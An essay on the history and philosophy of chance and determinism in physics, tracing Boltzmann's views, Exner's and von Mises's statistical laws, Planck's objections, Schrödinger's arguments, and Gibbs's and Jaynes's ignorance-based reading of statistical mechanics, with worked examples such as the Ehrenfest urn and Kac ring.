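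His 1895 remark about averages concerns H. He explains that a calculated rate of fall in H doesn't hold for every instant and "is only an average value", although the more molecules there are, the shorter the time for which it holds good. He illustrated this with a die. In a long series of throws, we expect each run of 600 to contain about 100 ones. Suppose one run contains 200. To measure how unusual a run is, we divide its number of ones by 100, subtract 1 and square the result to get y. For this run, y is 1. If we move the run forward by 60 throws, the 60 throws that drop out probably contain about 20 ones, since a third of the throws in the run were ones, and the 60 new throws probably contain about 10. That leaves 190 ones, and y falls to 0.81. It would fall by the same amount if we moved the run backward.

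Boltzmann calculated that the average slope for cases like this is −1/3, and stressed that it isn't a slope in the ordinary sense. The actual points jump about, and a curve through them has no definite direction at any one place. He thought the same was true of H.

This may be how the date of 1895 arose, though that is a guess. In the letter, a law that looks exact gives averages over short times, and it becomes more accurate as the number of molecules grows. Section 91 applies the same idea to the equations for the molecules themselves, a step Boltzmann had not yet taken in 1895. The probabilities in the letter apply to the starting states of a gas and to the moments at which one looks at it. They can also apply to the states of whole regions of the universe, since he ends with an idea of his former assistant, Dr Schuetz, that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and our part of it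 is one of the rare exceptions.

### Unique determination as a condition of science

In 1899 Boltzmann lectured on the foundations of mechanics at Clark University in Massachusetts. In the second lecture he said that any scientific insight presupposes that natural processes are "unambiguously determined", and that in mechanics this principle applies to motions. If bodies moved at random, so that the same circumstances led sometimes to one motion and sometimes to another, we could only "look with curiosity at how things run" and couldn't investigate them.

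That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had given up determinism a year earlier. But Boltzmann at once pointed out a problem with the principle that the same circumstances always lead to the same motion. Strictly speaking, a body's circumstances include the whole universe, which is never in the same state twice, so the principle would be useless. He therefore restricted it to say that a body must always move in the same way if its *immediate surroundings* are in the same state.

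This makes the principle usable but riskier, since a body might respond to something far away. We must also decide what counts as immediate surroundings. On one theory, each small piece of matter is affected only by the pieces right next to it, and gravity reaches a stone through some medium in between. Boltzmann found this theory attractive but refused to build on it because it went well beyond the known facts. For a falling stone, he said, we must count the whole Earth as part of the surroundings and leave out the Moon and the stars, which have no noticeable influence. (The Moon changes a stone's weight by about one part in ten million.) He admitted that it is "a pure assumption" that we can always draw the boundary to include everything that matters, and that only experience could justify it afterwards.

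Put this way, the principle doesn't conflict with section 91, which does not say that molecular motion is undetermined. Suppose that two molecules start with the same velocity, in surroundings that look exactly alike, and end up moving slightly differently. A physicist who followed the principle would conclude that the surroundings were not really alike, and would look for whatever was missing from the description. If the entities in the medium were missing, the physicist would include them in the surroundings, just as one would add the Moon if one's scales were good enough. It may also be true that a physicist can treat molecules as random when studying a whole gas and as determined when studying one molecule, but the two texts can be reconciled without this distinction.

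Boltzmann's argument for the principle is weaker than his statement of it, because he considers only two possibilities, that circumstances fix a body's motion or that its motion follows no rule. He leaves out a third, that circumstances fix the *probabilities* of different motions. We can investigate things that behave this way, such as Boltzmann's dice. He remarked in 1895 that we can't prove that 6,000 throws will give any particular number exactly 1,000 times. For a fair die, though, the number of ones will fall outside the range from 900 to 1,100 only about once in 2,000 such series. We can test this prediction, and use it to check whether a die is loaded, without knowing what decides a single throw. Science needs some regularity in nature, but that regularity could be statistical.

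### Pictures, and habits of thought

When Boltzmann called unique determination a precondition, he probably didn't mean to claim very much about the world, given what he thought theories were. In a lecture in Munich, also in 1899, he said that no theory coincides with nature and that each is "only a mental picture of phenomena". In an encyclopedia article on models, first published in 1902, he compared the relation between thoughts and things to that between written notes and musical sounds. A higher note is written higher on the page, so the notation preserves the order of the pitches, but the ink doesn't otherwise resemble a sound.

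Boltzmann concluded that two quite different theories could be equally simple and fit the phenomena equally well, and that both would then be equally correct. At Clark University, he gave the example of a small elastic ball moving inside a hollow one. One can explain the motion by collisions, as in the theory of molecules, or by a Hertz-style limit on how far apart the balls' centres can be. He called this one and the same natural process, explained in two ways.

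By this standard, the strict medium and the random medium would be two pictures of the same molecules. If they were equally simple and gave the same averages and scatter, Boltzmann would have had no reason to say that only one of them could be correct. He treated the old dispute about whether matter is continuous similarly, asking instead which picture represents the observed properties of matter more accurately.

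He also held that no equation represents any process with absolute precision, because every equation idealises. This makes the phrase "approximate formulas" in section 91 less striking. The new idea in that section was that the molecular equations might be averages over something else.

However, Boltzmann was just as modest about the theory of atoms, which he defended as hard as anyone, so his modesty about theories doesn't show a special doubt about determinism. He argued that physicists can't avoid hypotheses and should choose between them by how fruitful they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had no doubt that the atomic hypothesis would be the more successful one. The same entry describes his views as quite compatible with those of Ernst Mach, the Viennese physicist and philosopher who thought that science should describe the relations between observations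 as economically as possible.

Boltzmann came closest to questioning determinism itself when he discussed where our belief in causes comes from. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had held that the mind brings the law of causality to experience, so everything we experience must obey it. Boltzmann agreed that we are born with certain habits of thought and couldn't have complex experiences without them. But he thought these habits had evolved, like the eye and the heart, because they were useful to our ancestors. Their usefulness explains why we find them so compelling, but it doesn't guarantee that they are always right.

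He said that such habits can overshoot the mark. A baby's urge to suck keeps it alive, but the baby will also suck on things that don't feed it. Similarly, looking for causes usually serves us well, so we go on to ask what caused a coincidence, or what causes everything to have a cause. Boltzmann thought the first question leads to superstition and the second to useless philosophical puzzles. He also compared people who trust the supposed laws of thought to someone who notices that "down" is the same direction everywhere they go and concludes that nobody can live on the other side of the Earth.

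These remarks come partly from a lecture on statistical mechanics that he gave in St. Louis in 1904, two years before his death. In it he repeated that the lawlike character of natural processes is a basic prerequisite for all knowledge. He then said that it makes no sense to ask in general whether cause and effect are linked by some kind of necessity. In his view, the only sensible question is whether a given phenomenon always comes with certain others or sometimes occurs without them, which is a question for experiment. Boltzmann did not suggest that the link ever fails, but if we need experiments to find out, they could show that it sometimes does.

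The same lecture is also the best evidence of how he thought about molecules at the end of his life. He proposed to explain nature by means of a huge number of tiny moving individuals that obey the laws of mechanics, and he remarked that "no attempt has yet been made to conceive them otherwise". This would be a strange remark if he believed he had made such an attempt himself in 1898, though "yet" does leave room for somebody to try. Probability enters the lecture through the starting conditions. Statistical mechanics, he said, studies a large collection of mechanical systems that start in the most varied ways, and it has to take equal probability as given because nobody can derive it from anything more basic. He blamed this difficulty for the continuing dispute over the proof of Maxwell's law of velocities.

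Boltzmann mentioned radium, whose decay later became the standard example of irreducible chance. William Ramsay had recently observed that the gas given off by radium turns into helium, and Boltzmann hoped that such discoveries would reveal what atoms are made of. He did not discuss whether anything determines when a particular atom decays.

### Doubter, forerunner or agnostic

Del Santo reads Boltzmann as someone who doubted that perfect determinism was possible at the microscopic scale. Section 91 gives this reading some support. It concerns individual molecules, and Boltzmann was prepared to think that their present positions and velocities don't determine their future. If determinism "at the microscopic scale" means that the molecules by themselves form a deterministic system, he doubted it in print. But Del Santo uses the sentence as evidence against determinism in general, and quotes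 it only as far as the words "average values", leaving out the medium that produces the averages. Without the medium, the averages seem to result from chance alone.

The claim that Boltzmann was first is also doubtful. In 1873 Maxwell argued that unstable mechanical systems might leave room for an undetermined free will, and later that decade the French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq built a theory of life and free will on cases in which the equations of mechanics seem to allow more than one future. Both men wanted to find gaps in mechanics, a motive Boltzmann did not share. In a 1904 talk on happiness to the Vienna Philosophical Society, he said that heredity, will, pleasure and pain have simple beginnings that we can readily understand in mechanical terms, and he rejected the idea of a separate mind that acts on the brain.

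In *Vienna indeterminism* (1999), the philosopher of science Michael Stöltzner places Boltzmann in a line of thought, running from Mach to the Viennese physicist Franz Exner, about whether the laws for the basic constituents of nature are statistical. It began when Mach redefined causality as a functional dependence between quantities, which requires only that when one quantity changes, another changes with it in a definite way. Kant had held that something must obey the law of causality to count as an object of experience. After Mach, people in Vienna could no longer use causality as the test of what is real and needed another test. Boltzmann responded by reducing the properties of bodies to precisely defined atoms and their interactions. He also thought that our finite powers of reasoning already imply a kind of atomism. In St. Louis, he argued that we can form a consistent idea of a continuous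 body only by starting with a finite number of particles and letting that number grow.

Stöltzner attributes to Exner, not to Boltzmann, the idea that all apparently deterministic laws are only the large-scale limit of an irreducible indeterminism. So it is fair to call Boltzmann a "forerunner" if the word describes what others did with his work. He had shown that a law as secure as the second law of thermodynamics could be a matter of probability, and in section 91 he extended this idea, at least as a possibility, to the laws of motion for molecules. To go further, others had only to suppose that no strict laws lay beneath the probabilistic ones.

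Others could read the same work in the opposite way. In *Vienna Indeterminism II* (2002), Stöltzner describes the debates between Exner and Max Planck as partly a struggle between Vienna and Berlin over Boltzmann's philosophical legacy. His dissertation, *Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy* (2003), traces two readings of Boltzmann's statistical mechanics into the 1930s. The dispute probably wouldn't have lasted so long if Boltzmann had clearly committed himself to chance or clearly ruled it out.

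Boltzmann can also be read as an agnostic who treated determinism as a rule for research and left open whether it always holds in nature. This reading puts him close to Mach, who wrote in 1905 that neither determinism nor indeterminism can be proved, but that "during research, every thinker is necessarily a theoretical determinist". The French mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly thought that science has to postulate determinism, and that each success then counts in its favour.

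The agnostic reading fits the texts best. It explains how Boltzmann could say in the same lecture that unique determination is a precondition of all scientific insight and that we purely assume we can always find the surroundings that do the determining. It also fits his view that our belief in causes is an inherited habit, which may be wrong in places. He could call determination a precondition and still be agnostic about it, because a precondition of finding something out doesn't guarantee that there is something to find. Someone searching the house for lost keys has to assume they are there, but may be wrong.

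There is little sign that Boltzmann considered the modern alternatives and declined to choose between them, which is what "agnostic" implies. At Clark University he rejected a lawless kind of chance, in which bodies move now this way and now that. He didn't discuss a world in which individual events have no sufficient cause but their probabilities obey exact laws, although he had spent most of his career working out what such laws would look like for gases and dice.

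## Who made chance basic before quantum mechanics, and was the argument sound?

Boltzmann suggested in 1898 that the equations for single molecules might give only averages, but he still imagined a medium that produced those averages. Before quantum mechanics arrived in 1925, others went further and supposed that there need be no strict underlying law. Most of them came from Vienna, where Boltzmann had taught. An American philosopher had supposed this even earlier.

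### Peirce's irregular universe

In April 1892 *The Monist* published *The Doctrine of Necessity Examined* by Charles Sanders Peirce, a logician who had also spent some thirty years making precise measurements for the United States Coast Survey. He had told the editor that his topic would be "chance, without any degree of conformity to law". He argued against the widespread belief that laws fix every detail of what happens. Hauptli's commentary on the essay (2014) describes Peirce's alternative as a nature that contains both chance and regularity.

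Peirce knew from his own work how rough most measurements are, and he compared the usual published values of physical constants to an upholsterer's measurements of carpets and curtains. He argued that the more carefully one tests a law, the more surely one finds small, irregular departures from it. Physicists attributed these to errors of observation. Peirce didn't say they were wrong, but he doubted that observation could ever prove a law exact. He was right about that, because a measurement that is good to one part in a million can't distinguish an exact law from one with random departures of one part in a billion. But such a measurement isn't evidence for the inexact law either, and departures from laws have often shrunk as instruments improved, which suggests that many of them came from the instruments.

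Peirce also thought that laws need explaining. Nobody asks why a tossed coin sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails, but if it landed heads every time we would want to know why. He concluded that the regularities of nature must have developed gradually out of chance. He also argued that exact laws only carry forward what is already there, so they can't explain how the world became so varied. A determinist can answer that all the variety was present in the initial state, much as Boltzmann traced the one-way behaviour of gases to the way the universe began. Peirce saw no advantage in accepting everything arbitrary at the start instead of bit by bit. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that his view is as good as the determinist's, not that it is better.

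### Exner's rectoral address

Franz Serafin Exner (1849–1926) reached a similar view from physics. He was an experimentalist and a colleague of Boltzmann's in Vienna, where he studied atmospheric electricity and the theory of colour. His students included Lise Meitner and Erwin Schrödinger.

Exner presented his view of natural laws in his inaugural speech as Rector of the University of Vienna. *"Philosophysics" at the University of Vienna* (Del Santo and Schwarzhans, 2021) dates the speech to 1907, but its printed title, as listed in *Quantum randomness is chimeric* (2021), gives 15 October 1908. "Everything that happens in nature is the result of random events", he told his audience. He said we call a regularity a law when it is so probable that human beings can treat it as certain. Exner thought a law requires an inconceivably large number of events, such as molecular collisions. With fewer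 events, he thought, there are only regularities, which become more doubtful as the number of events falls, until only chance remains.

In lectures published after the First World War, he argued that any law we observe may be an average of this kind, and may therefore fail over very short times and distances. For example, a cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. If their positions are independent, the number typically varies by its square root, or about two parts in ten billion, so the density looks constant. A cube one thousandth of a millimetre across holds about 25 million molecules, and the variation is 0.02%. A cube a hundred times narrower holds about 25, the variation is 20%, and the law of constant density no longer holds. Short times have the same effect. About three million molecules strike a square micrometre of wall in a nanosecond, but only about 30 in a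 hundred-thousandth of a nanosecond.

These figures would be the same if every molecule followed a strictly determined path. Exner went further and suggested that the laws for the molecules might also break down if we could look closely enough. Del Santo considers this more radical than Boltzmann's position, since it makes determinism merely apparent even for large bodies. *Światy indeterministyczne* (2017), a Polish study of Exner and the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, calls the idea surprising but not naive, because Exner knew the physics of his day and its open problems well. Still, he was arguing by analogy that because the second law of thermodynamics had seemed strict but turned out to be statistical, the other laws might be statistical as well. Such an analogy can justify saying that they may be, but Exner made a stronger claim in 1908.

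### Laws about frequencies

Many of Exner's contemporaries objected mainly that his view hardly made sense, rather than that it was false. They thought of a law of nature as a statement of what causes what, so no law could cover an event without a sufficient cause. Boltzmann himself had argued in 1899 that if bodies moved at random, we could only watch them with curiosity.

Mach had already loosened the connection between laws and causes by redefining causality as functional dependence between quantities, and a frequency can be one of those quantities. The share of radium atoms that survive, for example, is a definite function of the time elapsed. Half are left after about 1,600 years and a quarter after 3,200. By Mach's standard this counts as a law, whether or not anything causes a given atom to decay when it does.

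The other change was in what probability meant. For Laplace, giving an event a probability of one half meant admitting that we don't know something. On the frequency view, it means that the event happens in half the cases in a long series, which is a fact about the series that anyone can check. Stöltzner explains that adopting this view let Exner regard observable collectives (whole series or populations) as the basic realities. A statistical law could then describe a collective as directly as Newton's laws describe a planet's motion, without being a substitute for unknown facts about the collective's members.

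In Stöltzner's account, the Viennese physicists also accepted that the very improbable events allowed by Boltzmann's theory, such as a gas gathering in one half of its box, really can happen. They shifted the burden of proof to determinists, who had to give evidence for strict laws beneath the statistical ones. Giovanelli (2025), in *Parallel Convergences*, describes Exner as the historical link from Mach and Boltzmann to the next generation, and adds that by 1936 Ernst Cassirer, a philosopher from the very different Kantian tradition, had come to share their view that statistical laws are fundamental.

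Richard von Mises (1883–1953), an applied mathematician who worked mainly on aerodynamics, made the frequency view exact. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) calls him "an uncompromising frequentist". In 1919 he defined a collective as an endless series that meets two conditions. The frequency of each result must settle to a fixed value, and that value must be the same in any part of the series selected by a rule fixed in advance. An endless series that alternates heads, tails, heads, tails fails the second condition, because every odd-numbered toss is heads and somebody who bets only on those tosses can win every time.

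Neither condition depends on whether the individual results have causes. A long series of ordinary coin tosses passes every practical test for a collective, even though mechanics determines how each coin will land. So although the frequency view and Mach's idea of causality made basic chance thinkable, they were not evidence for it.

Around 1920 von Mises brought chance into the foundations of statistical mechanics. According to *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), Boltzmann's ergodic hypothesis was that, if the microstates of a given energy are divided into small cells, the system spends the same amount of time in each. Von Mises proposed to drop this unproved hypothesis and assume instead that the system moves from cell to cell with fixed probabilities.

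Suppose there are just three cells, and that at each step the system stays where it is with probability 1/2 or moves to either of the others with probability 1/4. If it starts in the first cell, the probabilities for the three cells develop as follows:

(1, 0, 0) → (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) → (3/8, 5/16, 5/16) → (11/32, 21/64, 21/64)

The probabilities approach 1/3 each, and the difference from 1/3 shrinks to a quarter of its size at every step. With any number of cells, the probabilities also become equal over time if the system can get from each cell to every other, it has some chance of staying put, and the probabilities of all the moves into each cell add up to 1. This last condition has the same role here as the conservation of phase-space volume has in mechanics.

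A strict law might instead take the system from the first cell to the second, then to the third, and back to the first. The system would spend equal time in each cell, as the ergodic hypothesis requires, but anyone who knew where it started would always know where it was, so its probabilities would never even out. Von Mises's transitions therefore give an approach to equilibrium that the ergodic hypothesis alone does not. But he had to assume the transition probabilities, which a determinist would want to derive from the motion of the molecules.

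Mathematicians call a process of this type a Markov chain, and *From Boltzmann to random matrices and beyond* (2014) describes Boltzmann as "proto-Markovian". It also notes that one can always view such a process as the deterministic evolution of a probability distribution. In the example, nothing fixes the next cell, but each set of probabilities follows exactly from the one before, a possibility Boltzmann had left out in 1899.

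### Planck's reply

Max Planck put the opposing case in a 1914 address, later translated as *Dynamical Laws and Statistical Laws*. He began by comparing two similar-looking processes. If you join two upright glass tubes at the bottom and pour mercury into one, it flows until the levels are equal. If you drop hot iron into cold water, heat flows until the temperatures are equal. Planck held that the mercury *must* sink because it obeys a dynamical, or strictly causal, law, while the heat obeys a statistical law and will only very probably flow from the iron to the water. One sign of the difference is that the mercury overshoots and, without friction, would swing forever, whereas the heat never swings back.

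Planck accepted that physics needs statistics. He described a uranium atom that remains unchanged for millions of years and then explodes with no known cause, while an apparently identical atom beside it survives. Heating or cooling the atoms makes no difference. He admitted that it seemed hopeless even to guess at a dynamical law for this, and that the statistical theory of radioactivity had been a great success. But he insisted that no statistical law could be final, and said of statistics that "while it often has the first, it never has the last, word". Boltzmann had compared the equations for molecules to the averages of meteorology, whereas Planck praised a plan by the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes to reduce all of meteorology's statistics to physical laws.

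Planck argued that statistical laws could not be fundamental, because physicists can calculate probabilities exactly only if strict laws hold for the simplest events, "in the smallest microcosm". Stöltzner traces this view to Planck's reading of Kant and notes that Planck's student Moritz Schlick, later the central figure of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, at first shared it.

Planck confuses exact probabilities with exact predictions. If a die has a probability of 1/6 of showing a six on each throw, and the throws are independent, the probability of a hundred sixes in a row is (1/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁸. This calculation requires 1/6 to be the right probability, but it doesn't require anything to determine the result of each throw. Planck's own example of radioactivity also counts against him, since physicists were making exact and successful calculations about it without any dynamical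 law for the atoms.

He had a better argument in the conservation of energy. If the higher mercury rose by itself while the lower mercury sank, energy would come from nothing, and no one has ever seen this happen. A supporter of Exner could answer that even this law might hold only on average, since a column of mercury contains so many atoms. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average when atoms and light exchange it, and Schrödinger welcomed the idea. Within about a year, Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger in Berlin and Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon in Chicago tested it by scattering X-rays off electrons, and found that energy and momentum are conserved in each collision.

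So at least one law that holds for large bodies is not just an average over lawless events. But this doesn't restore determinism, because the conservation laws leave many outcomes open. When two equal balls collide, they can fly apart in countless directions without changing the total energy and momentum. Something else must determine the direction, which could be the exact way they meet or chance.

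### A hundred balls and two urns

We can test Exner's inference on a 1907 model by Tatiana Ehrenfest and Paul Ehrenfest, a former student of Boltzmann's. It has two urns and some numbered balls. At each step somebody draws a number at random and moves the ball with that number to the other urn. The urns represent the two halves of a box of gas, and the balls represent molecules that move between them.

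Put 100 balls in the first urn. The first move certainly takes one out, because there is nothing in the other urn to come back. Later, when the first urn holds m balls, it loses one with probability m/100 and gains one with probability (100 − m)/100. The average change is therefore

(100 − m)/100 − m/100 = 1 − m/50

which is zero at 50 balls and removes 2% of any difference from 50. After t moves the expected number is

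50 + 50 × 0.98ᵗ

After 50 moves this comes to about 68. Individual runs typically vary by about four balls either way. With a million balls and correspondingly more moves, the variation would be too small to notice, and the decline would be smooth enough to look like a strict law. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, derive this curve for any number of balls and treat it as a toy version of the Boltzmann equation.

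The urn supports the first half of Exner's case, since every move happens by chance and yet the whole follows a steady law. It is also an answer to Planck, because the formula is exact even though no strict law governs any single ball.

But to infer that a real gas runs on chance, we would also have to know that strict laws for the molecules could not produce the same curve. A model by the mathematician Mark Kac shows that they can. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) uses it to illustrate Boltzmann's account of irreversibility. The model is a ring of equally spaced points with a ball on each. Each ball is black or white, and some of the gaps between the points carry a marker. At each step, every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marker. Nothing in this is random, and any number of steps can be undone by sending the balls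 back anticlockwise.

Let the ring have a million points and 10,000 markers, scattered about without any pattern, and let all the balls start white. Each ball crosses a marker in about 1% of its steps, so the excess of white over black shrinks by 2% at each step, exactly as the excess in the first urn does:

| Steps | Balls expected in the first urn (of 100) | White balls expected on the ring |
|---|---|---|
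| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 91 | 91% |
| 50 | 68 | 68% |
| 100 | 57 | 57% |
| 200 | 51 | 51% |

Dekkers and Landsman show that the ring obeys the same large-scale equation as a modified urn in which every ball has its own fixed probability of switching at each step. Someone who saw only the percentages over these 200 steps could not tell which model produced them.

After a million steps, each ball has gone once round the ring and crossed all 10,000 markers. Since that is an even number, every ball is white again. The balls in the urn also all return to their starting places, but only once in 2¹⁰⁰ moves on average, which takes about 40 million billion years at a million moves a second. But the quick return is peculiar to the ring, and other deterministic systems take far longer. Metzler, Kinzel and Kanter built a deterministic and reversible version of the urn in *On time's arrow in Ehrenfest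 models with reversible deterministic dynamics*. Their model visits each of its states once before it repeats. They found that the average time to get from equilibrium to a state far from it always grows exponentially with the size of the system, as it does with random moves.

The determinist has to assume that the markers are suitably scattered, because the ring follows the curve only if they are. If all 10,000 sat next to each other, most balls would not reach one in the first 50 steps, and those in the middle of the block would change colour 50 times and end up white. Only 50 balls in the whole ring would be black. Dekkers and Landsman show that the ring is guaranteed to follow the curve if the individual arrangement of markers is algorithmically random, which means roughly that it has no pattern a computer program could exploit. In the ring, only the starting arrangement has to be random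 in this sense, whereas in the urn the entire sequence of moves does. They regard justifying the assumption of such a start as a major open problem.

Somebody who believes in chance might claim an advantage here, because a chancy law supplies randomness as the system evolves, whereas in a deterministic theory the randomness has to come from the initial state. That is some advantage, but the large-scale law is the same in both cases, so it isn't evidence for chance.

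### Schrödinger before and after quantum mechanics

Erwin Schrödinger (1887–1961), whose equation became the basic law of quantum mechanics in 1926, has a reputation as a conservative who wanted to restore determinism. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Was Schrödinger ever a determinist?*, argue that this is wrong. Schrödinger had been Exner's research assistant, and in his inaugural lecture at Zurich on 9 December 1922 he defended Exner's view that the laws of nature may be entirely statistical. He called determinism possible but "by no means necessary", and on closer inspection "not at all very probable". The lecture was not printed until 1929. By then, Schrödinger remarked, quantum mechanics had brought Exner's ideas to the centre of attention without anyone mentioning Exner's name.

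In a talk in Berlin in June 1931, he asked why nobody had said forty or fifty years earlier that physics had to give up determinism. He gave three arguments, some much stronger than others.

Schrödinger began by claiming that "classical mechanics itself is indeterminate". To predict a molecule's path, we need its exact velocity at an instant. Newton defined this as the limit of distance divided by time as the time approaches zero, and Schrödinger suggested that this limit might not exist in nature. Suppose, for illustration, that a molecule's position is definite only to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres. If it travels at 500 metres a second and covers 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ metres between collisions, its velocity over that distance is definite to about 0.1%. Over a time 150 times shorter, it is definite only to about 20%. The velocity becomes less definite as the time shortens, so the molecule has no exact velocity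 for the equations to start from. Schrödinger introduced his supposition about nature with the word "possibly", so his argument shows only how classical determinism could fail. Max Born developed a related argument in 1955.

He next used Exner's argument. Physicists had believed in determinism because of the strict laws they observed. Once most or all of these laws turn out to be statistical, he said, "they cease to provide a rational argument for a retention of determinism". A molecule might then follow "an appropriate game of chance" rather than an exact law. He connected this with the fact that nature is mostly irreversible, as if chance explained why processes run in one direction.

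Boltzmann needed a special initial state to explain why heat flows one way, and a world that runs on this kind of chance needs one too, as the urn shows. If the 100 balls move at random for an immensely long time, the first urn will hold 68 at many moments. In 68% of these cases the next move will take it to 67. But Dekkers and Landsman confirm that the urn in equilibrium behaves the same way in both directions of time, so in 68% of the cases the number was also 67 one move *earlier*. The steady fall from 100 to 68 occurs because somebody put all the balls in one urn at the start.

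Schrödinger's third argument drew on quantum mechanics, which had abandoned continuous trajectories. He proposed that we might instead describe nature as a series of answers to yes-or-no questions. An exact position has infinitely many digits, and he doubted that nature contains so much detail. Del Santo and Gisin see this as an early use of the idea of information in physics. But a finite amount of detail is compatible with determinism. Two million answers completely specify Kac's ring, one for the colour of each ball and one for whether each gap has a marker, and they fix its entire future. The argument leads to chance only if the dynamics also makes unspecified digits matter later, as the laws for colliding molecules do.

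Schrödinger took a more careful position in a manuscript from about 1944–45 that he never published. Del Santo (2026) transcribes it in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*. The British mathematician Edmund Whittaker had claimed that no hidden fact about a photon, a particle of light, could determine whether it will pass through a polarising filter. The probability that it passes is cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the photon's polarisation and the filter. Whittaker supposed, for the sake of argument, that each photon carries a label, "pass" or "stop". Turning the filter while the photons were on their way would change the share that pass but not the labels.

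Schrödinger replied by giving each photon a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and letting it pass whenever x is at least sin²φ. At an angle of 30°, sin²φ is 1/4, so a photon passes if its x is 0.25 or more, and 75% of them do, as quantum mechanics predicts. The survivors all have numbers above 0.25, which would spoil the prediction for a second filter, so he added a rule that stretches these numbers back over the whole range:

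x′ = (x − sin²φ) / cos²φ

A photon with x = 0.7 leaves the first filter with x′ = 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. If the next filter is at 45° to the first, the photon passes again, because 0.6 is greater than sin² 45° = 0.5. The photon's number determines whether it passes each filter, yet the percentages are the same as if it passed at random.

He had therefore built a deterministic mechanism beneath a statistical law, although Del Santo stresses that he did so to refute Whittaker's proof and not because he believed in it. He concluded more generally that experiment and logic can never prove either determinism or indeterminism impossible, and can at most show that one of them is extremely inconvenient.

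In the same manuscript he called the argument from statistical laws "the strongest plea in favour of indeterminism", and said it was older than quantum mechanics. Until the 1870s, people based their idea of a law of nature on regularities they didn't know were statistical. The idea became so ingrained that they later felt obliged to imagine strict laws behind the statistical ones. He thought it would be an advantage if these strict laws turned out to be unnecessary, because we would then need only one kind of law. But a determinist can claim the same advantage by treating every statistical law as the result of strict laws and a suitable initial state.

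His point about where the belief in strict laws came from is sounder. The reliable flow of heat once looked like good evidence for determinism, because nobody knew how chance could produce anything so reliable until Boltzmann showed how. If a deterministic gas and a chancy gas would both almost certainly behave as we observe, the observation should not change our confidence in either. People who believed in determinism because nature is so regular have to go back to whatever they would have thought without that reason. People who believed in it for another reason, such as the success of Newton's laws for the planets, have to ask whether chance could have produced that regularity too.

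## How does statistical mechanics work if probability is only lack of knowledge?

A determinist still has to explain what the probabilities in a gas calculation mean. Laplace said they express our ignorance, and many textbooks give a version of this answer when they explain that nobody can solve the equations of motion for so many molecules. Uffink objects that this "motivation from deficiency" understates the role of probability, which helps explain how matter behaves as well as replacing a calculation we can't do. The modern ignorance account is more ambitious than the textbook version, and takes its mathematics from Gibbs and its philosophy from the physicist Edwin Jaynes.

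### An imagined crowd of gases

Gibbs (1902), in *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*, asked his readers to imagine a great number of systems of the same kind, each with its own positions and velocities. He studied how the whole collection, or ensemble, is distributed over phase space and how that distribution changes, instead of following any one system.

Suppose the ensemble has N members, with D members per unit of phase-space volume near some microstate. Then P = D/N is the probability density there, and adding up P over a region gives the share of the ensemble inside it. P stays constant around any member as it moves along its trajectory, because its close neighbours travel with it, so their number stays the same, and the motion conserves the volume they occupy.

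An ensemble is in statistical equilibrium if P also stays constant at every fixed point of phase space. The energy of an isolated system doesn't change, so any P that depends only on energy meets this condition. Gibbs studied two cases in particular. In the microcanonical ensemble every member has the same energy, and equal volumes within a very thin shell around that energy have equal probability. This is the statistical postulate that gave 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the box of 100 molecules. In the canonical ensemble the energy varies from member to member, and

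P = e^((ψ − E)/Θ)

where E is the energy, Θ has the role of temperature and ψ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gibbs picked this formula because it seemed the simplest conceivable. If a system consists of separate parts, each part obeys a law of the same form. For a gas of N single atoms, the energy typically varies by a fraction √(2/3N) of its average. With 10²³ atoms that is less than three parts in a trillion, so for most purposes the two ensembles give the same predictions.

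The mathematics doesn't involve knowledge, and neither do some interpretations of an ensemble. If the ensemble is only an imagined collection, P describes only imaginary gases, and we need a further reason to apply it to a real one. If the ensemble represents many real experiments with the same set-up, P is a claim about how often microstates occur in those experiments, and that claim could be false.

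Knowledge becomes relevant when we treat the real gas as if we had drawn it at random from the ensemble. Gibbs often described P this way, as the probability for an "unspecified system" that we know only to be a member of the ensemble. He remarked that people customarily describe anything "imperfectly known" as taken at random from many things that are completely described. He also came very close to Laplace's view when he applied his theorem without any ensemble, to a system whose equations of motion we know exactly but whose starting conditions we know only roughly.

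He didn't insist on this reading, though. In his preface he wrote that the laws of thermodynamics describe systems as they appear to beings who can't perceive anything as small as a single particle, and who can't repeat their experiments often enough to see any but the most probable results. This explanation appeals to the frequencies of results as well as to limited knowledge.

### The least biased guess

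Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, treated the whole subject as a form of statistical inference and not as a physical theory. Suppose we know the average of some quantity and nothing else. Countless probability distributions have that average. Jaynes recommended the one that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and he measured how noncommittal a distribution is by its information entropy, which the engineer Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948:

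S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible results. S is zero if one result is certain and largest if all are equally probable. For a fair six-sided die, S is ln 6, or about 1.79. The formula is Boltzmann's H with the sign reversed. According to the Santa Fe Institute Press's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes showed that the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs and the entropy of Shannon follow from the same logic.

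In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes illustrated the method with a die. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) connects this example with the physics. Somebody has thrown a die many times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 we would expect from a fair one. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

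The die might land on four half the time and on five the other half, which gives S = 0.69. Or it might land on one 30% of the time and on six 70% of the time, which gives S = 0.61. Both have the right average, but adopting the first means ruling out sixes and adopting the second means ruling out everything from two to five, and an average of 4.5 is no evidence for either exclusion.

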